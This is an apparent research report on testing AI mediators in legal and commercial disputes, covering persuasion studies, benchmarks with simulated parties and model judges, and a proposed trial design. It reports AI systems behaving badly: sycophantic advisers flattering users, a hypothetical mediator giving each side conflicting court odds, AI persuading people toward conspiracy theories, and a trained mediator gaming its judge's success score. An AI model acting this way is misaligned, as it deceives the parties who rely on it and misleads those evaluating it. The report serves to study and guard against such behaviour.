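The tenant may have got her 90% from a chatbot. The lawyers who told Law360 that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations also complained that clients now second-guess their lawyers more often. Lawyers have a stake in this, and some of those clients may be right. But Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests how a private adviser could do harm. The sycophantic AI was less likely than the other AI to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A landlord whose adviser never asks about the tenant's view will probably overrate his own case.

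As the last row of the table shows, the tenant now wants more than the landlord will pay, so they will probably not settle. If they have already settled for $1,500 and consult their advisers afterwards, each will think they lost $100 by signing. Their endorsement would fall, although the AI mediator did nothing wrong.

The AI mediator's developer would benefit from blaming every bad rating on someone else's chatbot, so an evaluator should ask the tenant what she thinks her chances were, and why, before accepting that explanation.

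### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best experimental evidence supports using a second conversation to correct the first. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People found the misleading AI more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, and no more biased. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and another AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

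This supports having someone with no stake in agreement review a settlement with each party. But a reviewer of Ben's settlement would have to find out whether he had been misled, which the second AI already knew about the people it spoke to. A reviewer can also push someone too far the other way. That did no harm when the theory was false, but a reviewer could talk Ben out of a good deal, and his rejection would then be as much a product of persuasion as his approval was.

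Waiting several months before asking the parties whether they endorse a settlement should greatly reduce the effect of the assistant's persuasion on their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with an AI and found that its effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. These figures don't show whether a three-day cooling-off period, like the one Welsh proposed for mediated settlements, would help. Persuasion may also fade less in private disputes, because people keep hearing about public policy from other sources, but no one will tell the tenant that she would have had an even chance.

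Comparing the settlement with no deal makes sense in theory, and Carroll and colleagues' test depends on it, but none of these experiments included it. The comparison can help only if the estimate of what happens without a deal comes from a source other than the AI mediator. In the second row of the table, both parties make this comparison and it misleads them.

The remaining option is to ask people what they believe as well as whether they approve. Before and after the mediation, an evaluator could ask the tenant what her chances are, what court would cost, and what she thinks the landlord refused to give. If her approval rose because the terms improved, her answers should be no further from an independent estimate than before. If her answers moved away from that estimate while the terms stayed the same, her approval deserves little weight. The experiments on persuasion support this method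 indirectly, because they repeatedly found that people approve of sources that have misled them. But nobody seems to have tried it on settlements, and it would not detect flattery, or framing that leaves every fact correct.

Developers can also reduce the problem by restricting how the AI argues. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. Limiting an AI mediator to short messages would probably help too, given what happened to the AI's advantage in the British study. Warning users may do some good, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect.

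Of these measures, the accuracy instruction and the independent review seem the best supported. Asking about beliefs comes next, mainly because it takes little effort and can show when the other two have failed.

### Where reality testing ends

Human mediators often persuade people, and some press hard for a settlement, so a defender of AI mediators can fairly ask why software should meet a standard that people don't. If a mediator correctly tells the tenant that her photographs of the flat won't convince a judge, she is better off hearing it, even if it comes from software and changes her mind completely.

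There are still reasons to be stricter with AI. A pushy human mediator affects only their own cases, while a tendency that a model acquires in training can affect every case on a platform. The AI can also produce arguments much faster than anyone can check them.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the AI mediator in the second row of the table is manipulating people, because it told one side that the tenant had a 30% chance of winning and told the other 70%. It could do this only because neither side heard what it told the other. A platform could catch this by comparing the odds its AI mediator gives to each side, which is much easier with chat logs than with a human mediator's private meetings.

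An AI mediator that makes 37 true claims, all of them in favour of signing, is harder to classify. Even if the tenant checked every claim, she couldn't check what the mediator left out. Reality testing should therefore cover the weaknesses of the deal as well as those of her case. It should also have a stopping point. The mediator could ask for her estimate first, give the main reasons for and against it, and drop the subject once she has answered, even if it thinks her answer is still too high.

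## Whether simulated parties and model judges can replace real people

Most tests of AI mediators use substitutes for real parties, because asking real parties weeks later whether they endorse their settlements takes too long for a developer who wants to compare several models on hundreds of disputes within a month. In some tests, onlookers rate what the mediator wrote. In others, language models play the disputants (simulated parties) or score the conversation (model judges).

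### Onlookers in place of parties

For an early test, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about matters such as lost parcels and noisy dogs, each with four messages between two people. Members of the research team wrote a mediator's reply to each dispute, and so did GPT-4o. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated GPT-4o's message at least as good as the human's in 84% of cases, and better in 60%. The results were closer when both chose a type of intervention, such as suggesting a break or encouraging the parties to share information. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 cases and the human's in 19.

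GPT-4o was compared with a weak set of human-written messages. The writers had no experience of mediation, and they often said who was at fault or dictated a solution, which mediators usually avoid. The people rating the messages had no mediation experience either.

One of the disputes also shows why an onlooker's preference may differ from a party's. A person asks someone to delete a picture of them from social media, and the other refuses and mocks them. The human mediator said the picture had to be deleted because keeping it without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is more diplomatic, but the person in the picture might well have preferred the mediator's blunter one.

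*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) used longer quarrels between real people who role-played the dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4 read the transcripts one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in disputes that settled, so it could detect when a dispute was going badly. The researchers then showed 106 crowdworkers one dispute each, with an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human novice. Of these crowdworkers, 71 rated GPT-4's intervention more effective and 35 the novice's. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had reported an earlier version of this comparison.

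In all these comparisons the conversation ends with the mediator's message, so nobody learns how the disputants would have replied. Onlookers can tell whether a message is clear, polite and even-handed. But an onlooker at the café mediation would probably have approved of the deal Ben signed, since even Ben hadn't yet thought of the joint statement.

In a second study in the 2026 paper, human novices mediated 98 live disputes, and the disputants rated the outcome, the process and the mediator. Hale and colleagues measured how closely each novice's interventions matched what GPT-4o would have done. Closer matches were associated with better ratings from the disputants and better objective outcomes. This is better evidence than the onlookers' votes because the ratings came from the parties, but GPT-4o didn't mediate any of these disputes. The novices who acted like it may have done better simply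 because they were paying more attention.

### Language models as disputants

Simulated parties can at least answer the mediator. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to build AgentMediation. They ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Two of their four measures come from the simulated disputants, who accept or reject the final proposal and then rate their satisfaction. A mediation succeeds only if everyone accepts. A model judge reads the whole conversation and assesses the other two, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit.

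The researchers also told the parties how to behave in some runs. All the scores below except success run from 0 to 100.

| Instruction to all parties | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Lawsuit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Look for a solution that suits everyone | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Put the others' interests first | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Put your own interests first | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

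The agreements in the third row look hollow. Almost everyone accepted, and the judge rated consensus high and the risk of a lawsuit lowest, but the parties were slightly less satisfied than parties with no instruction. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. These mediations would have ranked among the best if only success and consensus had been measured.

This is weak evidence about people, though. The researchers told the models to give way, and the models had presumably learned from human writing that people who always give way end up unhappy. The result shows that a model can play this part consistently, but not whether real accommodating people feel the same.

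Chen and colleagues also checked how realistic their simulations were. Legal experts reconstructed 20 real mediations by hand, and experts then compared these with the simulated versions on 18 points. Most comparisons were ties. But the experts thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in half the disputes, while they thought the reconstructed parties did so in 5%. They also thought the simulated parties were better at avoiding offence in 30% of the disputes. These are faults in a simulation, because real disputants are often rude and confusing, and a mediator has to cope with that.

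*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mediators that must decide for themselves when to speak. Claude Sonnet 4 played every party in six teaching cases from Harvard. After each turn, GPT-4.1 inferred the parties' positions on each topic and rated how far they agreed. The main measure is how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

With competitive parties, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with a basic one, and 10.7 with one that first diagnosed what was going wrong. With parties who avoided difficult topics, it rose by 17.5 points without a mediator but only 13.3 with the diagnosing one. Each figure averages just 30 conversations, but an active mediator could plausibly hinder parties who aren't fighting.

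GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of each intervention, for example whether it dealt with a misunderstanding or with somebody's anger. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with the intervention's immediate effect on agreement, and agreement often fell right after a highly rated intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject even good ideas, and that good mediators bring hidden disagreements into the open. One of the two measures may also be mostly noise. If Liu and colleagues are right about hidden disagreements, a mediator that does its reality testing properly will look worse for a while on any measure of agreement.

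*ProMediConv*, the benchmark whose mediators learned to end conversations early, shows that a mediator trained on such a score can do better on it than an untrained one while moving the parties less towards cooperation. The paper took 972 cases from published books on mediation and trained a mediator to persuade a model judge that the dispute was resolved. The trained mediator had the highest success rate, 91%, according to the same kind of judge. The benchmark also measures how far each party moves through four stages, from resisting a settlement towards cooperating. The trained mediator scored 0.99 on that measure. The same underlying model, with more elaborate prompts and no training, scored 1.09 but resolved only 77% of cases.

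### Forty disputes that would not settle

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these benchmarks. One AI model searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, from hospital closures to international conflicts. Another turned each dispute into a fictional negotiation between two parties over up to four topics. Each party divides 100 points among the topics, as Ana and Ben did, and has a private fallback if the talks fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays both parties. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation, but not the points, and it decides when to speak.

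Yun and colleagues wanted to credit mediators only for disputes that wouldn't have settled anyway, so they ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. They stopped at 40 scenarios, five from each field.

Then they varied the scenarios in five ways, one at a time:

- The parties could be competitive, avoid conflict, or put the other side first.
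- A third party could join.
- The dispute could have a history five times as long.
- Each party could be calm or quick to anger.
- The parties could have American, Chinese or Korean cultural profiles.

With the original version, this makes 15 versions of each scenario and 600 conversations for each of the eight mediators.

A model judge, also DeepSeek-V3.2, rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. The researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them across topics to get a consensus score, S. They then compare the final score with a mediator to the final score without one:

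Consensus gain = 100 × (S with − S without) / (1 − S without)

Suppose that without a mediator, Ana and Ben end up at 2 out of 5 on the lease, the name and the cash. A rating of 2 converts to S = 0.25. With a mediator they reach 3 on each topic, which converts to 0.5. The gain is 100 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 33, so the mediator closed a third of the gap between their result without one and full agreement.

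The best of the eight mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average gain of 34.4, and the worst, Qwen3-30B, had an average gain of 15.7. Across all eight, gains were highest in disputes between buyers and sellers (41.3) and lowest in disputes within an organisation (16.6). Responding quickly didn't help much, since the two mediators that responded fastest when agreement fell were among the three with the lowest gains.

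No human mediator took the test, so the results can't show that AI mediators manage only a third of what a good mediator would. The researchers also chose disputes that were hard to settle. The two commercial models were small versions, and stronger models have come out since. On the original versions of the scenarios, the best mediator, Qwen3-235B, closed 55.8% of the gap.

Some of the drop from there to 34.4 may also come from how the gain is calculated. The mediators' gains were between 14 and 67 points lower with parties who put the other side first than with the original parties, even though such accommodating parties ought to be easy to help. The filter ensured that the original parties would fail without a mediator, but it did not ensure this for the accommodating ones, who may have come close to agreeing by themselves. A mediator could then add little, and the formula would turn a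 small decline into a large negative gain. If a pair would have reached 0.9 alone and reaches 0.8 with a mediator, the gain is −100.

The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with those of two human readers, who scored 1,844 short exchanges from 144 of the conversations. The method from *ProMediate*, which rates every topic after every turn whether or not anyone has mentioned it, had a correlation of 0.37 with the readers' ratings. The paper calls the readers experts, but they were graduate students working under a researcher with academic training in negotiation and, according to an appendix, are not professional negotiators. Crowdworkers' ratings on the same scale had a correlation of only 0.33 with the readers' ratings. So the judge seems to apply the scale about as well as trained readers do.

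### Full marks for the wrong deal

If the café mediation took place inside this benchmark and ended with the deal Ben signed, both parties would accept every term, so each topic would get a 5 and the consensus gain would be 100. The deal with the joint statement would also get 100, although Ana and Ben both prefer it. So would a deal that gave Ben only the name, as long as the mediator had persuaded him to accept it. Consensus gain rises whenever the parties converge, regardless of the terms. The simulated parties have points that could help show how well the terms serve them, but the formula leaves those points out.

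Even a perfect judge wouldn't change this. The model and the two graduate students could all correctly conclude that Ben had accepted the deal, and he could still regret it a week later.

The scoring can also penalise the questions that would have helped him. Yun and colleagues score each intervention as well as the overall gain. An intervention's score is the change in consensus from just before it to five turns later, as a share of the remaining gap. Suppose Ana and Ben are at 4 on every topic, so S is 0.75, and the mediator asks when the café's sign comes down. They discover that they disagree, and their rating on the name drops to 2. S is now 0.58, and the question scores 100 × (0.58 − 0.75) / 0.25, or about −67. If they resolve the disagreement within five turns, the score recovers. But finding out whether the landlord will accept Ana as the only tenant takes longer than that, and a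 mediator that never asks loses no points, because simulated parties never have to get the landlord's agreement.

The hospital scenario also doesn't test whether a mediator can uncover hidden interests. One of its topics is whether the chief executive should apologise in public, which is similar to Ben's joint statement. But that topic is on the agenda the mediator receives from the start, so a mediator could do very well without ever discovering an interest that nobody had listed.

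Yun and colleagues acknowledge that mediation also involves satisfaction, fairness and trust, but leave these to future work because they depend on the parties' perceptions and are harder to score reliably.

### How simulated parties differ from people

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 human versions of the jersey dispute with 250 by each of four models. The researchers gave the models personalities and priorities in the same proportions as among the human participants. The last column shows the gap between the two sides' scores.

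| Who played both sides | Walked away | Average rounds | Average gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 13.5 |

No model imitated people best in every respect. Claude's mix of tactics, such as threats, appeals to rules and concessions, was the closest to people's, but Claude never walked away. The anger GPT-4.1 expressed rose and fell most like people's. All four models expressed more anger than people did, and it varied less from one dispute to the next.

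The walk-away rates are the most worrying result for anyone testing a mediator. Changing only the model that played the parties moved the rate from 0% to 53%. In the experiment with human sellers and a simulated buyer, the rates with and without an AI mediator differed by only about seven percentage points. More than half of the unmediated disputes in that experiment ended in a walkout, compared with 13% here, where people were on both sides. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but perhaps even one simulated party is enough to change how a dispute goes.

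Simulated parties can also concede far too readily. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models haggling over a house with people who had done the same exercise. The seller could accept anything above $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. The median price between people was $230,000, midway between those limits. With GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini on both sides, it was $225,000, a price at which the seller gained nothing from the sale. Sellers played by three of the models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

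Bargaining power also had little effect on the prices the models agreed. When Shah and colleagues gave one side a better alternative or a tighter deadline, prices still tended to end up near one end of the range. People put much more effort than the models into finding out what the other side wanted. Active listening and sympathetic questions were the main approach in 30% of the human negotiations and in under 5% of any model's.

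A simulated seller who concedes the whole bargaining range is very easy to satisfy. A mediator could propose $225,000, get quick agreement from both sides, and appear to be excellent. Larger and newer models may bargain more sensibly.

Giving the models personalities helps only a little. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personality's effect on which offers the models accepted partly matched its effect in people, but its effect on how well they did in the negotiation did not.

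As a sensible precaution, Yun and colleagues reran three of their mediators with Qwen3-235B instead of DeepSeek as the disputants. The size of the gains changed, but the pattern mostly held, with the mediators still doing best on the original scenarios and worse with a third party or a long history. So a comparison between two mediators may hold when the simulated parties change, even if their absolute scores don't. However, both sets of parties were language models and could share habits that people don't have.

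### Judging how somebody feels

Model judges agree least with experts on satisfaction, the measure closest to endorsement. Chen and colleagues had legal experts score 50 simulated cases for each of three measures and compared the majority's answer with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 for the risk of a lawsuit, 0.52 for consensus, and 0.36 for satisfaction.

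The experts didn't agree with each other about satisfaction either, with a score of 0.34. The model's result therefore looks less bad, because it had no reliable answer to match. If trained lawyers reading the same transcript can't agree on how satisfied a party is, a better model is unlikely to do better. Finding out requires asking the party, which in this case was also a language model.

Model judges may also disagree with simulated parties about which mediator is better. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 hostile threads from Reddit and had 12 models write calming messages. A model judge gave all 12 an average between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, so the scores barely separated a tiny open model from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers then had simulated users continue the threads after reading messages from the six open models, and measured how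 hostile the replies were. They report that the two methods showed different trends. If the reported numbers are reductions in hostility, as the paper's discussion implies, Llama-3.2-3B scored lowest with the judge but reduced the simulated users' hostility the most, by a narrow margin.

Experienced mediators are probably better judges than crowdworkers or students, and *ProMediConv* recruited eight of them to decide whether simulated disputes had really been resolved. Their verdicts correlated at 0.74 with the measure of how far the parties' behaviour had shifted. That is encouraging for the measure, but the mediators were still judging simulated parties.

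A model judge would be more convincing if its scores predicted what real parties said about their settlements weeks later. None of these benchmarks tests that. The Habermas Machine came closer by predicting how people would rank its statements, but those people answered within minutes.

### Faults that simulation can find

Simulation works best when the researchers have planted the right answer themselves. They could hide the café's tax bill in Ana's instructions and see whether the AI mediator asks about the money before promising it to Ben by Friday. They could give Ana and Ben different ideas of what "the name" includes. They could tell the model playing Ben that he wants a joint statement but should mention it only if asked what he would like the staff to hear. They can then check whether the subject came up before the mediator proposed a deal, without having to interpret a language model's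 reaction to the deal.

Chen and colleagues similarly compared the legal provisions their mediators cited with those human experts had listed for the same disputes. DeepSeek-V3 found 30% of the experts' provisions unaided and 36% with a search tool. A mediator that misses nearly two-thirds of the relevant law shouldn't tell anyone what a court would do, however unrealistic the simulated parties were.

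Simulation is also good for catching breaches of clear rules. An AI mediator shouldn't repeat to Ana what Ben told it in confidence, give the two sides conflicting estimates of their odds in court, or propose a deal it knows is worse for one of them than walking away. Such faults may be rare, so finding them can take many conversations. If a mediator leaks a confidence once in 500 sessions, a study of 50 real disputes has only about a 10% chance of including a leak, while 5,000 simulated sessions should include about ten, without harming any real person.

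A failure in these tests is more informative than a pass. A mediator that leaks simulated parties' confidences isn't ready for real ones, but a mediator that keeps confidences may still produce settlements that people regret. Developers should at least run the tests with several different models as the parties, because the results depend on how readily the parties walk away. A pushy mediator will seem to settle every dispute if they never do, and a patient one will seem useless if half of them leave no matter what it does.

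## How to test an assistant for endorsed settlements

An AI mediator that passes these simulations still needs a trial with people who have to live with the result. Nobody seems to have run the full test proposed below, but courts and researchers have used most of its parts, including many of the questions.

An evaluator first asks each party privately what they want, then randomly assigns the dispute to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. After the talks end in a settlement or an impasse, an independent reviewer shows each party the alternatives, including no deal, and asks whether they endorse the outcome. The evaluator asks again after two weeks, and checks after six months whether the parties have kept to the terms and whether new problems have come up.

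### Before the talks

The evaluator needs a record of each party's priorities from before any mediator could influence them. Some possible questions are:

- "What results are you hoping to get today?"
- Do you think the other side wants the exact opposite of what you want?
- How would you divide 100 points among everything you want, including things nobody has mentioned yet?
- What will you do if there is no agreement, and how do you expect that to turn out?
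- Who else will the outcome affect?

The first question and the idea for the second come from the surveys in *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016). The other three questions are new.

The same neutral interviewer should question people in all three groups, because an interviewer can change the answers. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute with roommates by talking to an AI or a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. The AI inferred the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals, but its messages were about twice as likely to affirm what a student had said. On a five-point scale, students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important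 than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. These groups were small, but if each mediator conducted the interview later used for scoring, the interviews could produce part of the difference in the mediators' scores.

The mediators shouldn't see the evaluator's list, because finding out what people want is part of their job. A careful interview may also help the people who get no mediator, which would make both kinds of mediator look less useful than they are.

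### Assigning disputes at random

Both parties should agree to take part before they learn their group, or people who dislike AI will drop out of the AI group but not the other two. Random assignment is possible even in very difficult cases. *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* reports a trial with separating parents who had described high levels of violence. The trial compared ordinary litigation (67 cases) with two kinds of mediation designed to keep the parents safe (129 cases combined), one of them held by video.

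Each dispute should be counted in the group it was assigned to, whatever happens next. Resolution Systems Institute summarises a study of 4,083 civil cases that a court in Washington, D.C., sent to mediation. Of these, 45% settled before the mediation session, 12% at the session and 21% afterwards. An evaluator who counted only the cases that reached a session would miss many of the settlements, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

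The human mediators should be professionals who earn the same whether or not the parties settle. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the mediators were novices who got a bonus only if there was a deal, which gave them a reason to push for one. People with a real dispute have to know whether their mediator is a machine, but it is better if the reviewer and the staff who make the follow-up calls can't tell.

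### Reviewing the outcome

Each party fills in a short questionnaire on the day the talks end. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2005), in *Subjective Value Inventory*, provide 16 questions about subjective value, which people can answer even after an impasse. The questionnaire should also ask "Did you feel pressured by the mediator to reach an agreement?", which Hedeen (2002) suggests in *Using Participant Feedback to Evaluate and Improve Quality in Mediation*, and "Who suggested the possible solutions?", from the District Court of Maryland's *Confidential ADR Participant Survey* (2014). Answers to the second question would show how much of the settlement came from the AI. Someone other than the mediator should collect the forms. Hedeen warns that answers given this soon after the talks may reflect a feeling of accomplishment or exhaustion.

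Within a few days, a reviewer with no stake in agreement reads the terms and both private lists, then talks to each party alone. She gives her own estimate of what would happen without a deal and looks for changes that both parties would prefer. With Ana and Ben, she might ask what the staff will hear about the closure, and so discover the joint statement. She could also ask these questions, most of which adapt the U.S. Institute for Environmental Conflict Resolution's *Mediation Participant Evaluation*:

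- From 0 to 10, how far does the agreement take account of your key interests?
- How confident are you that it can work in practice?
- What would you most likely have done without a mediator, and would that have served you better?
- Would you prefer any of the alternatives I have shown you?

The parties can switch to a better deal if both want to, but otherwise the original stands, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlements. The mediator gets no credit for a deal the reviewer found. After an impasse, the reviewer looks for a deal both parties would have accepted.

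The reviewer is the most expensive part of this test and probably the least reliable. She may miss what the mediator missed, or talk someone out of a good deal. Having two reviewers work separately on some of the same cases would show how much the results depend on the reviewer.

### Two weeks and six months later

Two weeks after making their choice, the parties answer the main question: "Knowing what you know now, would you make the same choice again, rather than any of the alternatives you have seen or no deal?" Only a yes counts as endorsement. People who walked away answer the same question about walking away. The two-week delay is a judgment call, meant to avoid asking too early or too late.

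The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale*, which measures distress or remorse after a healthcare decision, can add detail. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* gives its five statements and the scoring. People rate how far they agree that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Each answer converts to a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. Suppose Ben disagrees that signing was right (75), agrees that he regrets it (75), is neutral about whether he would do it again (50) and whether it was wise (50), and disagrees that it did him a lot of harm (25). His average is 55. The scale has no standard cut-off, but according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat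 anything above 25 as important regret.

Small changes in this score mean little. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an agreement of 0.71 between repeated answers, where 1 would be perfect. The scale also can't replace the review. The tenant who took $200 because she misjudged her chances in court might score 0, since nobody has told her what she gave up.

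After six months, the evaluator asks:

- Have you and the other side each carried out none, some or all of what was due by now?
- Have any new problems come up between you?
- Have you agreed to change any of the terms?
- If you didn't settle, what happened to the dispute?

Hedeen's follow-up survey has versions of the first and last questions. For disputes that didn't settle, the answer options include a hearing, an informal agreement, dropping the matter, and no resolution yet. The question about new problems comes from Charkoudian and colleagues, who found that only 20 of 162 people reported any. With so few reports, a small trial couldn't detect a difference between the groups on this measure. The evaluator should also check court records.

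The third question distinguishes changes the parties agreed to from terms they broke. *Child custody mediation and litigation* reports on parents 12 years after they were randomly assigned to mediate or litigate. Those who mediated made more changes to their children's living arrangements than those who litigated, apparently in most cases because they were cooperating. Satisfaction fell over time in both groups, so without the comparison group, someone might have blamed mediation for the decline.

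### Counting every dispute

Suppose two AI mediators each handle 100 similar disputes. A settlement here counts as endorsed only if both parties endorse it two weeks later, and as regretted otherwise.

| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90 | 60 |
| Endorsed | 60 | 54 |
| Regretted | 30 | 6 |
| Impasse | 10 | 40 |
| Endorsed, per dispute | 60% | 54% |
| Endorsed, per settlement | 67% | 90% |

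A has the higher rate of endorsed settlements per dispute, while B has the higher rate per settlement. The rate per settlement is a poor main measure because it leaves out the disputes the mediator failed to settle. A mediator could score 100% by settling only the easiest of 100 disputes, provided the parties endorsed that settlement.

But the rate per dispute counts a regretted settlement the same as an impasse, even though the settlement is usually worse. Someone who walks away can still go to court or try again, while someone who signs a bad deal has often given up that right. Without a penalty for regret, a mediator also can't lower its score by pressing doubtful parties to sign. Hedeen says that an unusually high agreement rate may be a sign of undue pressure, so A's 90% should be checked for it.

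If we subtract c points for each regretted settlement and add 1 for each endorsed one, A scores 60 − 30c and B scores 54 − 6c. They tie at c = 0.25, so B is better if the harm from a regretted settlement is more than a quarter of the benefit from an endorsed one, which seems likely for most disputes.

Impasses have downsides too. In a Denver study that randomly assigned custody cases, those that mediation failed to resolve took the longest to finish, according to Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediating and Litigating Custody Disputes*, though they may also have been the hardest cases. If the evaluator deducts 0.2 points for every impasse, A scores 58 − 30c and B scores 46 − 6c, and the tie moves to c = 0.5. The evaluator should drop this deduction where the reviewer finds that no deal would have suited both parties. Nobody can derive the penalties from the data, so the evaluator should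 set them before seeing any results and publish the raw counts so that others can try different penalties.

Satisfaction ratings would have the same problem. Resolution Systems Institute also summarises a study of custody mediation in York County, Pennsylvania, in which satisfaction with mediation depended significantly on whether the parties had reached an agreement. A score based on satisfaction would therefore tend to favour whichever mediator settled more disputes.

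### Two verdicts per dispute

If Ana and Ben each have an 80% chance of endorsing a settlement, and their verdicts are independent, the chance that both endorse it is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A developer could truthfully advertise an 80% endorsement rate even though more than a third of the settlements lacked at least one party's endorsement.

The two sides' verdicts are probably not independent. A well-made deal may please both sides, while a lopsided deal pleases one at the other's expense. If each side endorses 80% of settlements, the share that both endorse could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The evaluator should report this share as well as each side's rate, because a mediator that always favours landlords could have a decent average across the two sides.

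### How many disputes the test needs

Suppose the true endorsement rates are 70% with one mediator and 80% with another. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, the number of disputes needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

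With 0.7 and 0.8, this gives just over 293, so each of the three groups needs 294 disputes, or 882 in total. Detecting the smaller six-point gap between A and B would take about 1,070 disputes per group, so the 100 disputes in the example wouldn't show which was better. With groups of 50 to 59, the jersey experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

These figures assume that everybody answers. Charkoudian and colleagues tried each person up to five times and paid $10 for an interview, but reached only 41%. If each party had a 41% chance of answering, independently of the other, both would answer in only 17% of disputes, and the evaluator would need more than 1,700 disputes per group. A call after two weeks should reach many more people than one after several months. If 90% of people answer, both sides do so in 81% of disputes, and 363 disputes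 per group are enough, or 1,089 in total. The Washington court sent nearly four times that many to mediation in three years, but a new platform might take much longer to collect 1,089.

A bigger sample doesn't help if the people who drop out differ from those who stay, but the evaluator can work out how much this could matter. Suppose 294 of the 363 disputes in each group have complete answers, with 80% endorsed in one group and 70% in the other. Depending on how many of the missing settlements both parties endorsed, the rate for all 363 disputes could be anywhere from 65% to 84% in the first group and from 57% to 76% in the second. These ranges overlap, so the missing answers could reverse the result, but only if the two groups' dropouts differed greatly. The evaluator can look for such a difference by comparing the answers the dropouts gave on the day of the talks.

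### Planting hollow agreements

Another, much cheaper test shows whether an AI mediator can catch a hollow agreement before anyone signs it. Experienced mediators prepare 200 draft settlements, each with the private chats that led to it, and plant a fault in 40 of them. The chats are needed because Ben's draft alone would give no hint of the joint statement. The AI mediator approves each draft or says what is wrong with it, and it gets credit for flagging a faulty draft only if it identifies the planted fault.

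Suppose the AI mediator flags 30 of the 40 hollow drafts and 16 of the 160 sound ones. Its detection rate is 30/40 = 75%, its false-alarm rate is 16/160 = 10%, and 30/46 ≈ 65% of its flags are correct. All three figures are necessary. A mediator that flagged every draft would detect 100% of the hollow ones, but only 20% of its flags would be correct.

The 65% depends on how many faults the mediators planted. If only 40 in 1,000 real drafts were hollow, the same AI mediator would catch 30 of them and raise 96 false alarms, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a false alarm means one extra question for Ana about the tax bill, but not if it delays every settlement by a week.

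With only 40 planted faults, an AI mediator that catches 30 could plausibly have a true detection rate from 60% to 86%. An evaluator who planted eight faults of each of five kinds should also report the results for each kind, because the mediator could reach 30 by catching every fault of three kinds, six of the fourth and none of the fifth. That would be alarming if the fifth kind was pressure. Human mediators should review the same drafts for comparison.

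### Confidences and people outside the room

This test collects what people tell a mediator in confidence. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement*, Kim (2026) warns that putting confidential settlement material into unvetted AI tools can lead outside companies to retain it, and can accidentally waive the legal privilege that protects talks with a lawyer. The parties should therefore know who will store their chats and for how long, and be able to take part without letting anyone use those chats to train a model. The Maryland consent form is a good starting point. It promised that the court wouldn't have access to people's personal information, and that whether they took part wouldn't affect their case.

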